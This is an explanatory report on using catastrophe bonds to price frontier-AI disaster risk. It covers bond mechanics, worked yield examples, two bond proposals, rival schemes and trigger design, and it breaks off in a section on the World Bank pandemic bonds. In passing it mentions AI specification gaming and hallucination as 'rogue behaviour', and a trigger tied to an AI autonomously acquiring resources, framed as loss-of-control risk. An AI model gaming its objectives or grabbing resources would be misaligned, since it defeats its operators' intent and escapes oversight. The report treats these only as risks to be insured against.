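# Catastrophe bonds as a market price for AI disaster risk

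## How a catastrophe bond works and why AI risk lacks a price

A catastrophe bond is a security whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens. In return, they receive a higher yield than safe bonds offer. Insurers developed catastrophe bonds in the 1990s, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in California in 1994 left them short of capital. They still use the bonds mainly for storms and earthquakes. Catastrophe bonds are a type of insurance-linked security, whose return depends on whether an insured or defined loss occurs.

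Investors demand a higher yield on a catastrophe bond when they think the disaster is more likely, so the yield gives some indication of their estimate of the risk. In principle, a catastrophe bond could also cover a disaster caused by frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models), and its yield would be a market price for that risk. No such bond is known to exist, and whether one could provide a usable price depends a good deal on how the contract works.

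### Where the money goes

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond is the party that buys protection through it, usually an insurer or a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). A separate company, the special purpose vehicle, sells the bonds to investors and signs a reinsurance contract with the sponsor. Pain (2024) explains in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* that the deal goes through the vehicle, which has an insurance licence, because investors who promised to cover the sponsor directly would be selling insurance without one.

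Investors pay the whole principal at the start, and the vehicle places it in a collateral account, typically in highly rated money-market instruments. The sponsor pays premiums, which fund the investors' coupons (Burnecki, Teuerle and Zdeb, 2025, *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions*). If no qualifying disaster happens before the bond matures, usually after about three years, investors get their principal back. If a disaster meets the trigger, the vehicle sells collateral and pays the sponsor. The trigger is the contractual condition for payment, and can be based on the sponsor's own losses or the magnitude of an earthquake, for example.

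This arrangement makes the price easier to interpret. The yield on an ordinary corporate bond includes compensation for the risk that the borrower will go bankrupt. The buyer of a catastrophe bond is much less exposed to the sponsor's bankruptcy, because the collateral sits in a separate account. Part of the coupon also follows money-market rates, so a change in interest rates barely moves the bond's value. The price therefore mostly reflects compensation for bearing the disaster risk, which makes it a better starting point than an insurer's share price for estimating the probability of a disaster from market prices.

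### A worked example

Suppose a three-year, $100 million bond covers an insurer's hurricane losses. Investors start to lose principal once a hurricane costs the insurer more than $1 billion (the attachment point), and they lose all of it if the cost reaches $2 billion (the exhaustion point). The collateral earns 4% a year. On top of this, investors receive 10% a year for bearing the disaster risk, which is called the spread.

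In a year without a large hurricane, the collateral earns $4 million and the sponsor pays $10 million, so investors receive $14 million. After three such years, they have collected $42 million and get their $100 million back. The sponsor has spent $30 million on protection it didn't end up needing, like a homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire.

Now suppose that a hurricane at the end of the second year costs the insurer $1.4 billion. Between the two points, the share of principal that investors lose rises in a straight line with the insurer's loss:

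share lost = (loss − attachment point) ÷ (exhaustion point − attachment point)

= ($1.4 billion − $1 billion) ÷ ($2 billion − $1 billion) = 40%

The sponsor receives $40 million and $60 million stays in the account. If the coupon now applies to the remaining principal and no hurricane triggers a payout in the third year, investors receive $8.4 million for that year and $60 million at maturity. With the $28 million from the first two years, they receive $96.4 million in total on their $100 million investment, because the coupons offset most of the $40 million loss.

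The sponsor's loss ran $400 million past the attachment point, but the bond paid only $40 million of that, because a $100 million bond covers a tenth of a billion-dollar layer. The sponsor has to buy other reinsurance for the rest or bear it. The bond also does not restore its limit once a disaster has used it up, which Pain notes is true of most insurance-linked securities, unlike traditional reinsurance.

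What would make a 10% spread worth accepting? The usual starting point is the expected loss, the average share of principal that investors lose per year. A specialist modelling firm normally estimates it for investors, together with the probability that they lose anything at all. Suppose the firm puts the yearly chance of a hurricane loss above $1 billion at 3%, and above $2 billion at 1%. Investors then face a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of losing part. If the partial losses average half the principal, the expected loss is

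(1% × 100%) + (2% × 50%) = 2% a year.

The "half" is an assumption, and a slightly high one. The expected loss must be between 1% and 3% whatever happens between the two points, but smaller disasters are usually more common than larger ones, which pulls the average down. For example, if the chance of exceeding a given loss falls along a power law from 3% to 1%, the expected loss is 1.7%. Either figure would be ordinary for this market. *Cat bond market breadth expands* (Evans, 2026) reports an analysis by the investment firm Euler ILS Partners in which the expected losses of new bonds concentrate between 1% and 3%.

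The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss, here 10 ÷ 2 = 5. The risk load is the spread minus the expected loss, here 8 percentage points. Investors earn this on average for bearing the risk, on top of the 4% from the collateral.

So the spread is not a probability. The 10% spread is more than three times the modelled yearly chance that investors lose anything, and ten times the modelled chance that they lose everything. A modelling firm estimates the expected loss, while the spread is the return that investors agreed to accept. Where a good model exists, the spread adds investors' judgement to the model's estimate. Without a good model, an observer has very little basis for working out how much of the spread reflects expected loss.

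### Related instruments and the present market

Three other instruments also pass insurance losses to investors. An industry loss warranty pays when a disaster costs the insurance industry more than a set amount. The insurer in the example might buy one that pays after any hurricane with industry losses above $50 billion. Some warranties also require the buyer to have suffered a stated loss of its own. A sidecar is a separate reinsurance company through which investors take a fixed share, perhaps a fifth, of all premiums and losses on a group of policies, including small losses. Collateralised reinsurance works much like traditional reinsurance, except that investors put up collateral in advance.

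Sidecars and collateralised reinsurance are private contracts, often for a single year, and their terms do not always become public. Pain classifies catastrophe bonds and industry loss warranties as tradable. Catastrophe bonds usually run longer than the warranties, so investors can keep revising their price for several years after the sale. This makes them the natural choice for tracking the price of a risk over time.

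The market is growing fast. *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026) reports that it passed $66 billion for the first time in November 2026. Late that month Artemis, a trade publication that tracks the deals, put it at $67.6 billion, with $22 billion issued during the year. Burnecki and colleagues say that catastrophe bonds make up almost half of all insurance-linked securities, which fits the $145 billion total in Beinsure's *Global ILS Market Reached $145 bn as Catastrophe Bonds Reshape Reinsurance* (2026).

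Nearly all of this money covers natural disasters, and most of it covers American ones. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) reports that bonds on US perils made up 81% of the amount issued in the second quarter of 2026. The 48 deals averaged $236 million. The insurer State Farm raised $1.5 billion. Jamaica's government bought $200 million of storm cover, and the governments of Tajikistan and the Kyrgyz Republic each bought $80 million of cover against earthquakes and extreme rain or snow. Every peril the sponsors disclosed was natural. Cyber attacks are the existing risk most similar to an AI disaster, and cyber bonds made up 1.7% of the market in Pain's count from late 2024.

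Sponsors sell catastrophe bonds to professional investors, mostly under Rule 144A, a US exemption from the usual registration requirements that lets institutions with at least $100 million in assets trade securities among themselves. Most of the money comes through specialist funds, whose managers can read the contracts and the risk models. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds invest in many of these funds, but Pain reports that they typically put less than 2% of their assets into insurance-linked securities. They invest for diversification, because a hurricane in Florida has little to do with the stock market. Swiss Re's *ILS market insights* (2026) again found a low correlation between catastrophe bonds and other financial markets in the first half of 2026.

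### Why AI risk has no price yet

Storm modellers can work from a long history of catastrophes, but frontier AI has no such history. When Burnecki and colleagues priced bonds on wind, thunderstorm and winter-storm losses in Texas and Oklahoma, they fitted their models to 163 catastrophes in Texas and 85 in Oklahoma, including 44 that hit both states.

AI has already caused losses. Ross (2026), writing for S&P Global, mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, a Hong Kong firm that lost about $25 million after a deepfaked video call, and lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives. Claims like these can support some insurance. Testudo, a start-up that Ross profiles, scans US litigation data and says it can quote a price for generative AI liability cover within an hour. But copyright suits, frauds and personal injuries can't be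 used to estimate how often the event that a frontier AI bond would cover, such as an AI-driven attack that shuts down a power grid, would occur. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds "virtually no relevant case law or loss data" for catastrophic AI risks.

Established insurers are backing away from AI risks in general. Verisk, a data company whose Insurance Services Office drafts the standard wordings that most carriers use, issued a set of exclusions with a January 2026 edition date. One of them, form CG 40 47, excludes generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), which is broad enough to cover every frontier model. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great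 American have also asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims, according to a Financial Times report that Ross cites.

It is still unclear how much cover insurers will withdraw. Commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, and the law firm Fenwick observes that insurers who clarify their position on AI more often exclude it than cover it. But Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) points out that the Verisk exclusion is optional, and that cyber, property or directors' liability policies may still pay for some AI losses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that how widely insurers use the exclusions may not be known until policies come up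 for renewal.

For catastrophes, though, the new exclusions change relatively little. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies already exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap what the insurer pays on any one claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that would hold even if no insurer adopted the Verisk forms. Over time, however, the exclusions make AI risk harder to price, because an insurer that does not cover AI collects no claims data on it and has little reason to pay anyone to model it.

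The closest thing to a price for catastrophic AI cover comes from Trout's conversations with insurers. If the law required frontier developers to carry catastrophe insurance of no more than a few hundred million dollars, a few specialist insurers might offer it for roughly 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout does not expect insurers to supply much more than $500 million of cover. An insurance premium and a bond's spread are both yearly payments per dollar of cover, so the sponsor in the worked example pays a rate at the top of Trout's range. But these rates are guesses about a hypothetical policy, and no one has traded on them. An insurer that does not know the odds will also charge for that uncertainty, and the estimate does not separate that charge from the charge for the risk itself.

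Some existing catastrophe bonds cover the AI industry's buildings and equipment, but their spreads don't reflect the risk of an AI disaster. Verisk's Harry White, in the Artemis report, lists data centres among the complex properties becoming more prominent in the US states exposed to severe thunderstorms. Willard (2026), in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures*, reports from an industry webinar that the market has room for such properties, with reservations about pricing and about how much value is concentrated in one place. Google's parent, Alphabet, turned to catastrophe bonds for earthquake insurance in 2020. The spread on a bond covering tornado damage to a data centre does not depend on whether the servers inside run a frontier model.

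A government may have the most practical need for a price. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for a single company. For a larger disaster, the state is the insurer of last resort by default. Trout suggests that it take on the role openly and charge premiums that reflect the risk. A premium that a government charges for promising to cover a developer's losses above some level is called an indemnity fee, and someone has to set its amount. On $50 billion of cover, an expected loss of 0.1% a year would justify a fee of $50 million and an expected loss of 2% would justify $1 billion, and no loss record rules out either figure.

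## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

Two proposals would use bonds to put a price on AI risk. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds against large disasters, such as an AI-run cyberattack that severely damages a power grid. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) focus on failures of today's systems and give a mathematical model of the return investors would demand. In both designs the AI developer buys the protection, whereas the buyer in an ordinary catastrophe bond is usually an insurer.

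### A coupon tied to safety audits

Reti and Weil start from two obstacles that keep insurers from covering AI catastrophes: there is no record of past losses, and a single disaster could exceed any one insurer's capital. Bonds help with the size of the loss because capital markets have far more money than insurers, but they do not by themselves supply the missing record.

The contract would work much like the hurricane bond described earlier, with an AI developer in place of the insurer. Reti and Weil don't settle on a trigger, but they suggest court awards, measurable events and industry-wide claims totals as candidates. Commenters on the AI Frontiers article suspected that the trigger was the hard part, and one objected that the worst disasters would leave no courts or industry behind.

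The spread on an ordinary catastrophe bond is normally fixed when the bond is sold. Reti and Weil would instead set each developer's coupon at a base rate plus a floating surcharge. The surcharge would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a standardised, independent assessment of the developer's safety practices and operational controls, so safer developers would pay less for their cover.

Nobody has built the index yet, but Reti and Weil point to organisations that already do some of the work. METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute test models for dangerous capabilities and unsafe behaviour, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to advance the auditing of frontier developers. An industry consortium or a standards body would combine the results into one score. Developers would also have to publish measurements of their risks and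 submit to outside audits, which Reti and Weil count as a benefit because investors could then judge the danger themselves. Reti has a commercial interest in the proposal, since Reti heads Exona Lab, which Reti's AI Frontiers profile describes as a start-up for AI risk quantification.

Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating, but the index is harder to validate. A rating agency can check its grades against decades of defaults, while no such record links safety scores to the frequency of AI catastrophes. Auditors may well be able to rank developers, for instance by how well each one protects its models from theft, but an audit cannot determine how large the surcharge should be, such as whether ten points on the index should cost a developer half a percentage point or five.

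### What the cover would cost

Reti and Weil put the expected loss at 2% of the collateral per year. From Artemis data they conclude that past bonds had risk multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with the higher figures on novel or poorly modelled risks, and they choose 4 to 6 for AI. They then add the expected loss to the multiplied figure, so the developer's yearly payment lies between

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%.

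To estimate how much cover this would buy, they work backwards from what developers might pay. Frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so a premium of about $10 million each does not seem implausible to Reti and Weil. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all took part, they would pay $50 million a year between them. This would support between

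$50 million ÷ 14% ≈ $357 million and $50 million ÷ 10% = $500 million

of cover, which Reti and Weil round to $350–500 million.

The formula counts the expected loss twice, because the multiple already includes it. Multiples of 4 to 6 on an expected loss of 2% give a spread of 8% to 12%, at which $50 million buys about $417–625 million of cover. A spread of 10% to 14% would require multiples of 5 to 7. The error makes the cover look somewhat more expensive than Reti and Weil's assumptions imply, but it does not undermine the proposal.

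Much more depends on the 2% expected loss. Reti and Weil call it an estimate, but they give no scenario, loss figure or model to support it. It is in the middle of the 1% to 3% range of expected losses for most new catastrophe bonds. With a multiple of 5, an expected loss of 0.5% would mean a spread of 2.5%, and the developers' $50 million would buy $2 billion of cover. An expected loss of 5% would mean a spread of 25% and only $200 million of cover. Reti and Weil calculated the 10–14% coupon from an assumed level of danger, so it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

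One could read the 2% as a target instead. The sponsor of a hurricane bond can set the attachment point to give an expected loss that investors like, raising it if the expected loss is too high. This requires a model that relates the size of losses to their probability. Without one, a developer that wanted to sell a 2% bond would not know whether to start the cover at $1 billion of damage or at $50 billion.

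Even $500 million is small next to the damage such disasters could cause, and is a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. Reti and Weil regard their figure as a floor and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required cover, more companies joined and investors gained confidence. At their coupon of 10% to 14%, that much cover would cost developers between $300 million and $700 million a year. If the same five companies split this equally, each would pay between $60 million and $140 million a year, up from $10 million.

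The amount a developer pays for cover also limits its financial incentive to be safe. If it pays $10 million a year, improving its score can't save it more than that, and Reti and Weil estimate current spending on safety and compliance at hundreds of millions of dollars. In a small market, the bad publicity from a poor score would probably hurt a developer more than the surcharge.

The arithmetic also puts the premiums of all five developers into one pool. A pooled bond would have one market price, for the chance that any of the five causes a catastrophe, and only the index would distinguish the developers. Yet Reti and Weil also want investors to compare yields across companies, which requires a separate bond for each. Divided equally, the cover comes to $70–100 million per developer, less than half the size of the average catastrophe bond in the second quarter of 2026.

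### Where the market's own view would show

If an index sets the coupon, the coupon reflects the auditors' judgement. Investors' judgement would most likely show in the bond's trading price instead.

Suppose a developer's bond has one year left. The collateral earns 4% and the index formula sets the spread at 10%, so the holder of $100 of principal will receive $114 if no catastrophe happens. Investors who consider 10% fair will pay $100 for the bond. If they want a spread of 14%, they will pay only

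$114 ÷ 1.18 = $96.61.

An observer who knows this price and the coupon can work backward to the 14%. The discount of $3.39 measures how far investors disagree with the index. The 14% is a spread, so it includes more than the probability of a disaster. For example, Reti and Weil expect an AI catastrophe to also bring down AI companies' shares, which could make investors more reluctant to hold the bond.

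The floating surcharge makes the price harder to interpret over a longer period. If auditors discover a serious weakness and the surcharge rises by exactly the amount investors demand for the added risk, the bond still trades at $100 even though investors now think a disaster is more likely. To estimate the risk, an observer has to combine the coupon with the discount and guess what surcharges investors expect between now and maturity.

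A fixed coupon would better show what investors think. They would bid for the spread at the sale, and later changes of opinion would appear only in the trading price. The audits would still be useful, because investors could read them before bidding. Reti and Weil's floating surcharge rewards developers for improving safety during the life of the bond, but it makes the price somewhat harder to interpret.

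### Bonds whose triggers developers write

Papyshev and colleagues focus on what they call rogue behaviour, a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or materially misleading outcomes. They set aside the debate over extinction and other extreme scenarios. Their examples include specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, and sustained hallucination, in which it is confidently wrong where accuracy matters. Some of the harms they discuss are tiny by the standards of the catastrophe bond market. In one case, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 after its Gemini model wrongly identified a man as the owner of a betting site. They would leave predictable incidents to ordinary insurance and use bonds for the rare, severe harms that insurers avoid.

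The developer would choose the event its bond covers and the threshold, and would have to specify both before the sale. Papyshev and colleagues deliberately offer no standard list of triggers. They argue that if developers cannot foresee every failure, no regulator or scholar can write a complete list in advance, and that any fixed list would soon be out of date. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and the credibility of its trigger. Investors, who need no expertise in AI safety, would compare the yields of bonds with different ratings. If the event happened, victims would receive the money without a long court case.

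Developers would pay the auditors, which would create a conflict of interest. Papyshev and colleagues suggest that a neutral party assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, and that auditors sell no consulting to the companies they rate. An oversight board could also review a random selection of reports.

Letting developers write their own triggers makes the bonds difficult to compare. A cautious developer might cover any incident that costs more than $10 million, and a reckless one only incidents above $1 billion. The cautious developer's bond could easily have the higher yield because it would pay out more often. An observer who ranked the two companies by yield would wrongly conclude that the cautious one was riskier.

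The auditors' role is also unclear. Papyshev and colleagues say that auditors cannot predict the unpredictable and can only certify that a developer follows the best available practices. In their mechanism, however, the auditor evaluates a system's expected impact and the variance of its possible outcomes, which, together with the trigger, determine the probability of a payout in their model. Certifying that a developer follows good practices does not produce an estimate of either quantity.

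### A model of the return investors require

The model has a representative investor with one unit of capital, who must invest all of it in either a safe asset or an AI risk bond. The safe asset returns r, which includes the original capital, so r = 1.04 means 4% interest. The bond returns R if the trigger does not occur and nothing if it does. The investor believes the trigger will occur with probability p.

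Papyshev and colleagues assume that the investor dislikes risk, and they represent this with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where w is the investor's final wealth and a measures risk aversion. Utility rises with wealth but never reaches 1, so each additional dollar is worth less than the one before. The safe asset gives a utility of 1 − e^(−ar). The bond gives u(R) with probability 1 − p, and u(0) = 0 with probability p, so its expected utility is (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)).

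If the bond were the better choice, more investors would buy it, which would push its price up and its return down. If it were the worse choice, the opposite would happen. The market settles where both assets are equally attractive:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Dividing both sides by 1 − p and solving for R gives the return that investors require:

R = −(1/a) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−ar)) ÷ (1 − p)].

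This return exists only if p is below e^(−ar). The bond's expected utility cannot exceed 1 − p, however high its return, and the safe asset provides at least that much utility when p is e^(−ar) or higher.

Take a = 1, r = 1.04 and p = 2%. Then 1 − e^(−1.04) is about 0.6465, dividing by 0.98 gives 0.6597, and

R = −ln(1 − 0.6597) ≈ 1.078.

An investor who cared only about the average outcome would accept the actuarially fair return of about 6.1% (1.04 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.061). Of the 7.8% return, 4 percentage points match the safe asset, about 2.1 compensate for the expected loss, and about 1.7 are the reward for bearing risk. With these values, no return would persuade the investor to buy the bond if p were above 35%. With a = 3, the limit falls to 4.4%. A failed sale, which Reti and Weil would treat as a warning of high risk, could therefore also mean that investors are very cautious.

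The spread here is 3.8 percentage points, a multiple of only 1.9. This is compatible with Reti and Weil's higher multiples, because the model does not fix the value of a. If a is about 2.3, the required return at p = 2% rises to 14%. But an investor with a = 1 would also require 14% if p were about 4.9%, so someone who knew only the return could not tell which case applied.

The rest of the model explains where p comes from. Papyshev and colleagues let Z stand for the impact of the AI system, with negative values for harm. Investors believe that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a mean μ and a scale s that determines the variance. The trigger occurs if Z falls to a negative threshold τ or below it, so

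p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

Two propositions follow. The first is that R falls as μ rises, because investors who expect a system to do more good on average think a payout less likely and accept a lower return. The second is that R rises with s if and only if τ lies below μ. In that case the trigger is in the harmful tail, and more uncertainty puts more probability there. Papyshev and colleagues conclude that developers who disclose more, and so reduce investors' uncertainty, will pay less. If investors already expected an outcome worse than the trigger, greater certainty would make a payout seem more likely and raise the required return, but the researchers doubt that anyone would use such a system.

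The table shows the size of these effects for an invented system with μ = 0, s = 1 and τ = −3.89, again with a = 1 and r = 1.04. The units of impact are arbitrary.

| Change from the starting case | Probability of a payout | Required return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Expected impact improves (μ rises to 1) | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Uncertainty grows (s rises to 1.25) | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Developer chooses a more remote trigger (τ moves to −5) | 0.7% | 5.2% |

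The more remote trigger cuts the required return by a third, although the system is as dangerous as before. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher yield if the trigger is too narrow, but in their own model a narrower trigger lowers the yield because investors lose their money less often. Investors do have a reason to demand a higher yield for vague wording, which leaves them unsure when they will lose their money. A broad trigger benefits victims, who do not buy the bonds.

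The argument for disclosure is also limited, because it assumes that disclosure reduces uncertainty without changing the expected impact. Suppose an audit of the system in the table lowers s from 1 to 0.9 but also reveals a flaw that lowers μ from 0 to −1. The probability of a payout then rises from 2% to about 3.9%, and the developer pays more because it disclosed the flaw. A developer that knows about such a flaw therefore has a reason to conceal it, unless the audit rules require disclosure.

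A more basic limit is that p is always what investors believe. Papyshev and colleagues say that even the developer does not know the actual distribution, and that only the investor's subjective one affects the price. Suppose the true probability of a payout is 10% a year and investors believe it is 2%. They require a return of 1.078 but on average get back 0.9 × 1.078 ≈ 0.97, a loss of 3%. Nothing in the model corrects this mistake, because all investors share the same beliefs and there are no better-informed traders to profit from it.

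Investors in a real market would learn from their losses, but slowly. If the chance of a payout is 10% a year, a three-year bond has a 73% chance of reaching maturity without one. Most groups of investors who had underestimated the risk fivefold would therefore get all their money back and see no reason to revise their estimate.

Papyshev and colleagues suggest, based on their analysis, that markets can govern AI risks autonomously if the bonds are well structured. Their model supports the narrower claim that safer developers will pay less for cover if their practices lead investors to believe a payout is less likely. Whether investors' beliefs match the real risk depends on the auditors, and the model does not describe how auditors would determine that risk.

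### Responses and rival designs

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) give the most direct response to Reti and Weil. They doubt that a bond market would work well in practice as a way to gather scattered private information about AI's tail risks, because the bonds are complex and frontier developers know far more about the risk than potential buyers do. The bonds would still need a costly assessment before sale, so they argue that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. Weil is one of the report's many co-authors, though co-authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in it.

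The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the Catastrophic Risk Index would itself be a costly assessment. The remaining question is how much information the bond price would add to that assessment. If investors know little beyond what the auditors publish, the price will mostly reflect the auditors' view plus a charge for risk. The price will be more informative if some investors do their own research or suspect that the auditors are too lenient.

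Trout and colleagues also object to the cost of catastrophe bonds, since each dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral. An insurer can hold less capital than the total it has promised, because its policyholders are unlikely to all claim at once. They see catastrophe bonds as one possible layer of protection alongside special liability rules, a government backstop and a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

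Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues for such a mutual. Because the developers' own money would be at stake, it would enforce standards, arrange for members to review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Its advantage over a bond is that the people judging the risk would understand the technology. But a mutual sells nothing to outside investors, so it would not produce a market price. A government that wanted to know the cost of the risk would see only the contributions the members had set for themselves.

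Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose generating some of the missing loss data through an exercise for AI catastrophes, modelled on part of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and release malware against a large cloud provider at about the same time. Nearly all sizeable insurers in the market must answer, and the whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

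The insurers estimate how much a given disaster would cost if it happened, but calculating an expected loss also requires the disaster's probability. Suppose every insurer agreed that a particular AI-driven attack would cause $100 billion of damage and wipe out a bond's principal. The bond's expected loss would be 0.1% a year if such an attack came once in a thousand years, and 5% if it came once in twenty. The exercise would give investors a firmer idea of which disasters could reach the attachment point, but they would have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

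People in the catastrophe bond business have so far shown more interest in other uses of AI. Willard (2026) reports in *AI to drive catastrophe bond expansion, including into data centre risks* that Ethan Powell of the investment firm Brookmont thinks AI will help the market grow. In September 2026, Evans (2026) reported in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* that Baker of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, considered AI risk a factor for the future.

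*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers a bond sponsored by insurers or their reinsurers. Many companies build their products on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could lead to claims against many insurers at once. The bond could pay after an outage at a model provider, the withdrawal of a model or a large enough total of claims. One advantage is that insurers and reinsurers already use the catastrophe bond market. However, the bond would price the failure of a widely used model, which may be expensive without being a catastrophe in Reti and Weil's sense.

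The paper ranks six ways of handling this risk by their expected order of appearance, with catastrophe bonds fifth, ahead of only a government backstop. Contractual promises from model providers come first, and companies can already reduce their dependence on a single provider. Mutuals and reinsurance pools would follow. According to the paper, the bonds do not exist yet because nobody has found an acceptable measurable trigger. A long outage at a provider could cost insurers little, for example, while a brief fault could cost them a great deal.

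## What event should trigger payment

The price of a catastrophe bond reflects how likely investors think the event that triggers payment is. That event, called the trigger, may differ a good deal from the disaster the sponsor had in mind. Investors keep their money if a disaster doesn't meet the trigger, and they charge more if other causes could also meet it.

A hypothetical attack shows how much the trigger matters. Criminals use an AI agent to break into the control systems of a regional power grid. Three million customers lose power, and 1.2 million are still without it after 72 hours. The damage comes to $10 billion, of which insurers pay $2 billion. The agent runs on a frontier model whose developer has sponsored a $200 million bond. Five years later, the developer settles the victims' lawsuits for $600 million.

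The table shows the outcome for six versions of the bond. Where the terms give a range, the payout rises linearly across it, as in the hurricane example.

| Trigger | Terms | Who certifies | Payout | Time to payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's own losses | $500 million to $1.5 billion | The developer, with an outside reviewer | $20 million | Five years |
| Court award | Full payment above $500 million | A court | Nothing | – |
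| Physical event | Full payment if a million customers lack power for 72 hours | A calculation agent, from utilities' reports | $200 million | Weeks |
| Industry losses | $1 billion to $5 billion | A firm that collects insurers' claims figures | $50 million | A year or more |
| Modelled losses | The same range, applied to a model's estimate of $4 billion | A modelling firm | $150 million | Weeks or months |
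| Escrow, then judgment | Money set aside after the physical event and released if a court finds the developer liable | A calculation agent, then a court | Nothing | – |

Depending on the trigger, the same attack costs investors anything from nothing to their whole principal. The chance that a payout does not match the actual loss is called basis risk. All six triggers also require someone to survive the event and certify it.

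### The sponsor's losses and court awards

An indemnity trigger reimburses the sponsor's own losses. An insurer that sponsors such a bond has little basis risk, because the bond covers claims the insurer has to pay. An AI developer's losses are less closely related to the disaster. In the invented case, the developer pays a $600 million settlement and other people bear the remaining $9.4 billion. The settlement is $100 million past the attachment point, a tenth of the way from there to the exhaustion point, so investors lose a tenth of their principal.

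The price of this bond would mostly reflect the developer's chance of a large legal bill. Suppose investors put the yearly chance of such an attack at 1% and expect the developer to owe more than $500 million after one in five attacks. Their chance of losing money in a given year is then 0.2%. A new law that made developers liable without proof of negligence could raise this to almost 1%, even though AI would be no more dangerous.

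Lawsuits can also outlast a three-year bond. The contract would have to cover any attack that happens before maturity and hold the collateral until the lawsuits end. Pain found that investors in cyber bonds prefer rare, extreme events partly because unfinished claims make the collateral hard to manage. The developer might also settle too generously because investors pay part of the settlement. This temptation is modest here because the bond covers only a fifth of losses in its range, so the developer pays $80 million of every additional $100 million.

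If the trigger requires a court award, the developer can't choose the size of the payout but can still choose whether to settle. Reti and Weil describe court awards as accurate but slow, though awards are accurate only for cases that reach judgment. In the invented case, the developer settles and gets no payout, so a developer with this kind of cover would have a reason to go to trial and lose. The contract could also count settlements that a court approves, but then the developer could again agree to generous settlements at investors' expense.

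### Measured events

A parametric trigger depends on a measurement, such as the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane. A calculation agent, an independent firm named in the contract, compares the measurement with a threshold. Nobody has to wait for claims or lawsuits, and the sponsor usually can't influence the result.

A power cut is easy to measure, but measuring it doesn't show what caused it. Suppose storms leave a million customers without power for 72 hours once in twenty years on average, and AI-assisted attacks do so once in two hundred. A bond that pays out after any such power cut has about a 5.5% chance of paying out each year. If AI-assisted attacks became twice as likely, that chance would rise to only 6%, and an observer could easily mistake the change in the bond's price for a change in the cost of storm cover. The contract could require that a cyberattack caused the power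 cut, but somebody would then have to investigate the cause.

The trigger could also be something the AI system does. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI that autonomously gains access to resources above a certain threshold. A bond with this trigger could pay before anyone had suffered harm, and its price would reflect the risk of losing control over AI more than the risk of damage from it. It would pay nothing in the invented case, because the criminals directed the agent throughout. The evidence would also probably come from the developer's own logs, so whether the bond paid would depend on how closely the developer monitored its systems.

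Three existing sets of bonds give a better idea of how parametric triggers work in practice.

#### The pandemic bonds

In July 2017 the World Bank arranged up to $425 million of cover against epidemics in the world's poorest countries. Bonds supplied $320 million, and swaps with insurance companies supplied the other $105 million. Donor governments paid the premiums. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus payout, all of which had to hold together:

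- at least 250 cases on a rolling count
- at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- laboratory or other confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth of cases in the borrowing countries

The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, tested the growth condition for each week, using data from that week and the next. Covid-19 first met the condition in the two weeks from March 31 to April 13, 2020, and AIR reported this on April 16.

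The cover had two classes. Class B consisted of $95 million in bonds and $55 million in swaps, and paid in full. Class A, which mainly covered influenza, consisted of $225 million in bonds and $50 million in swaps, and only a sixth of it applied to coronaviruses. The total was therefore

$150 million + (16.67% × $275 million) ≈ $195.84 million.

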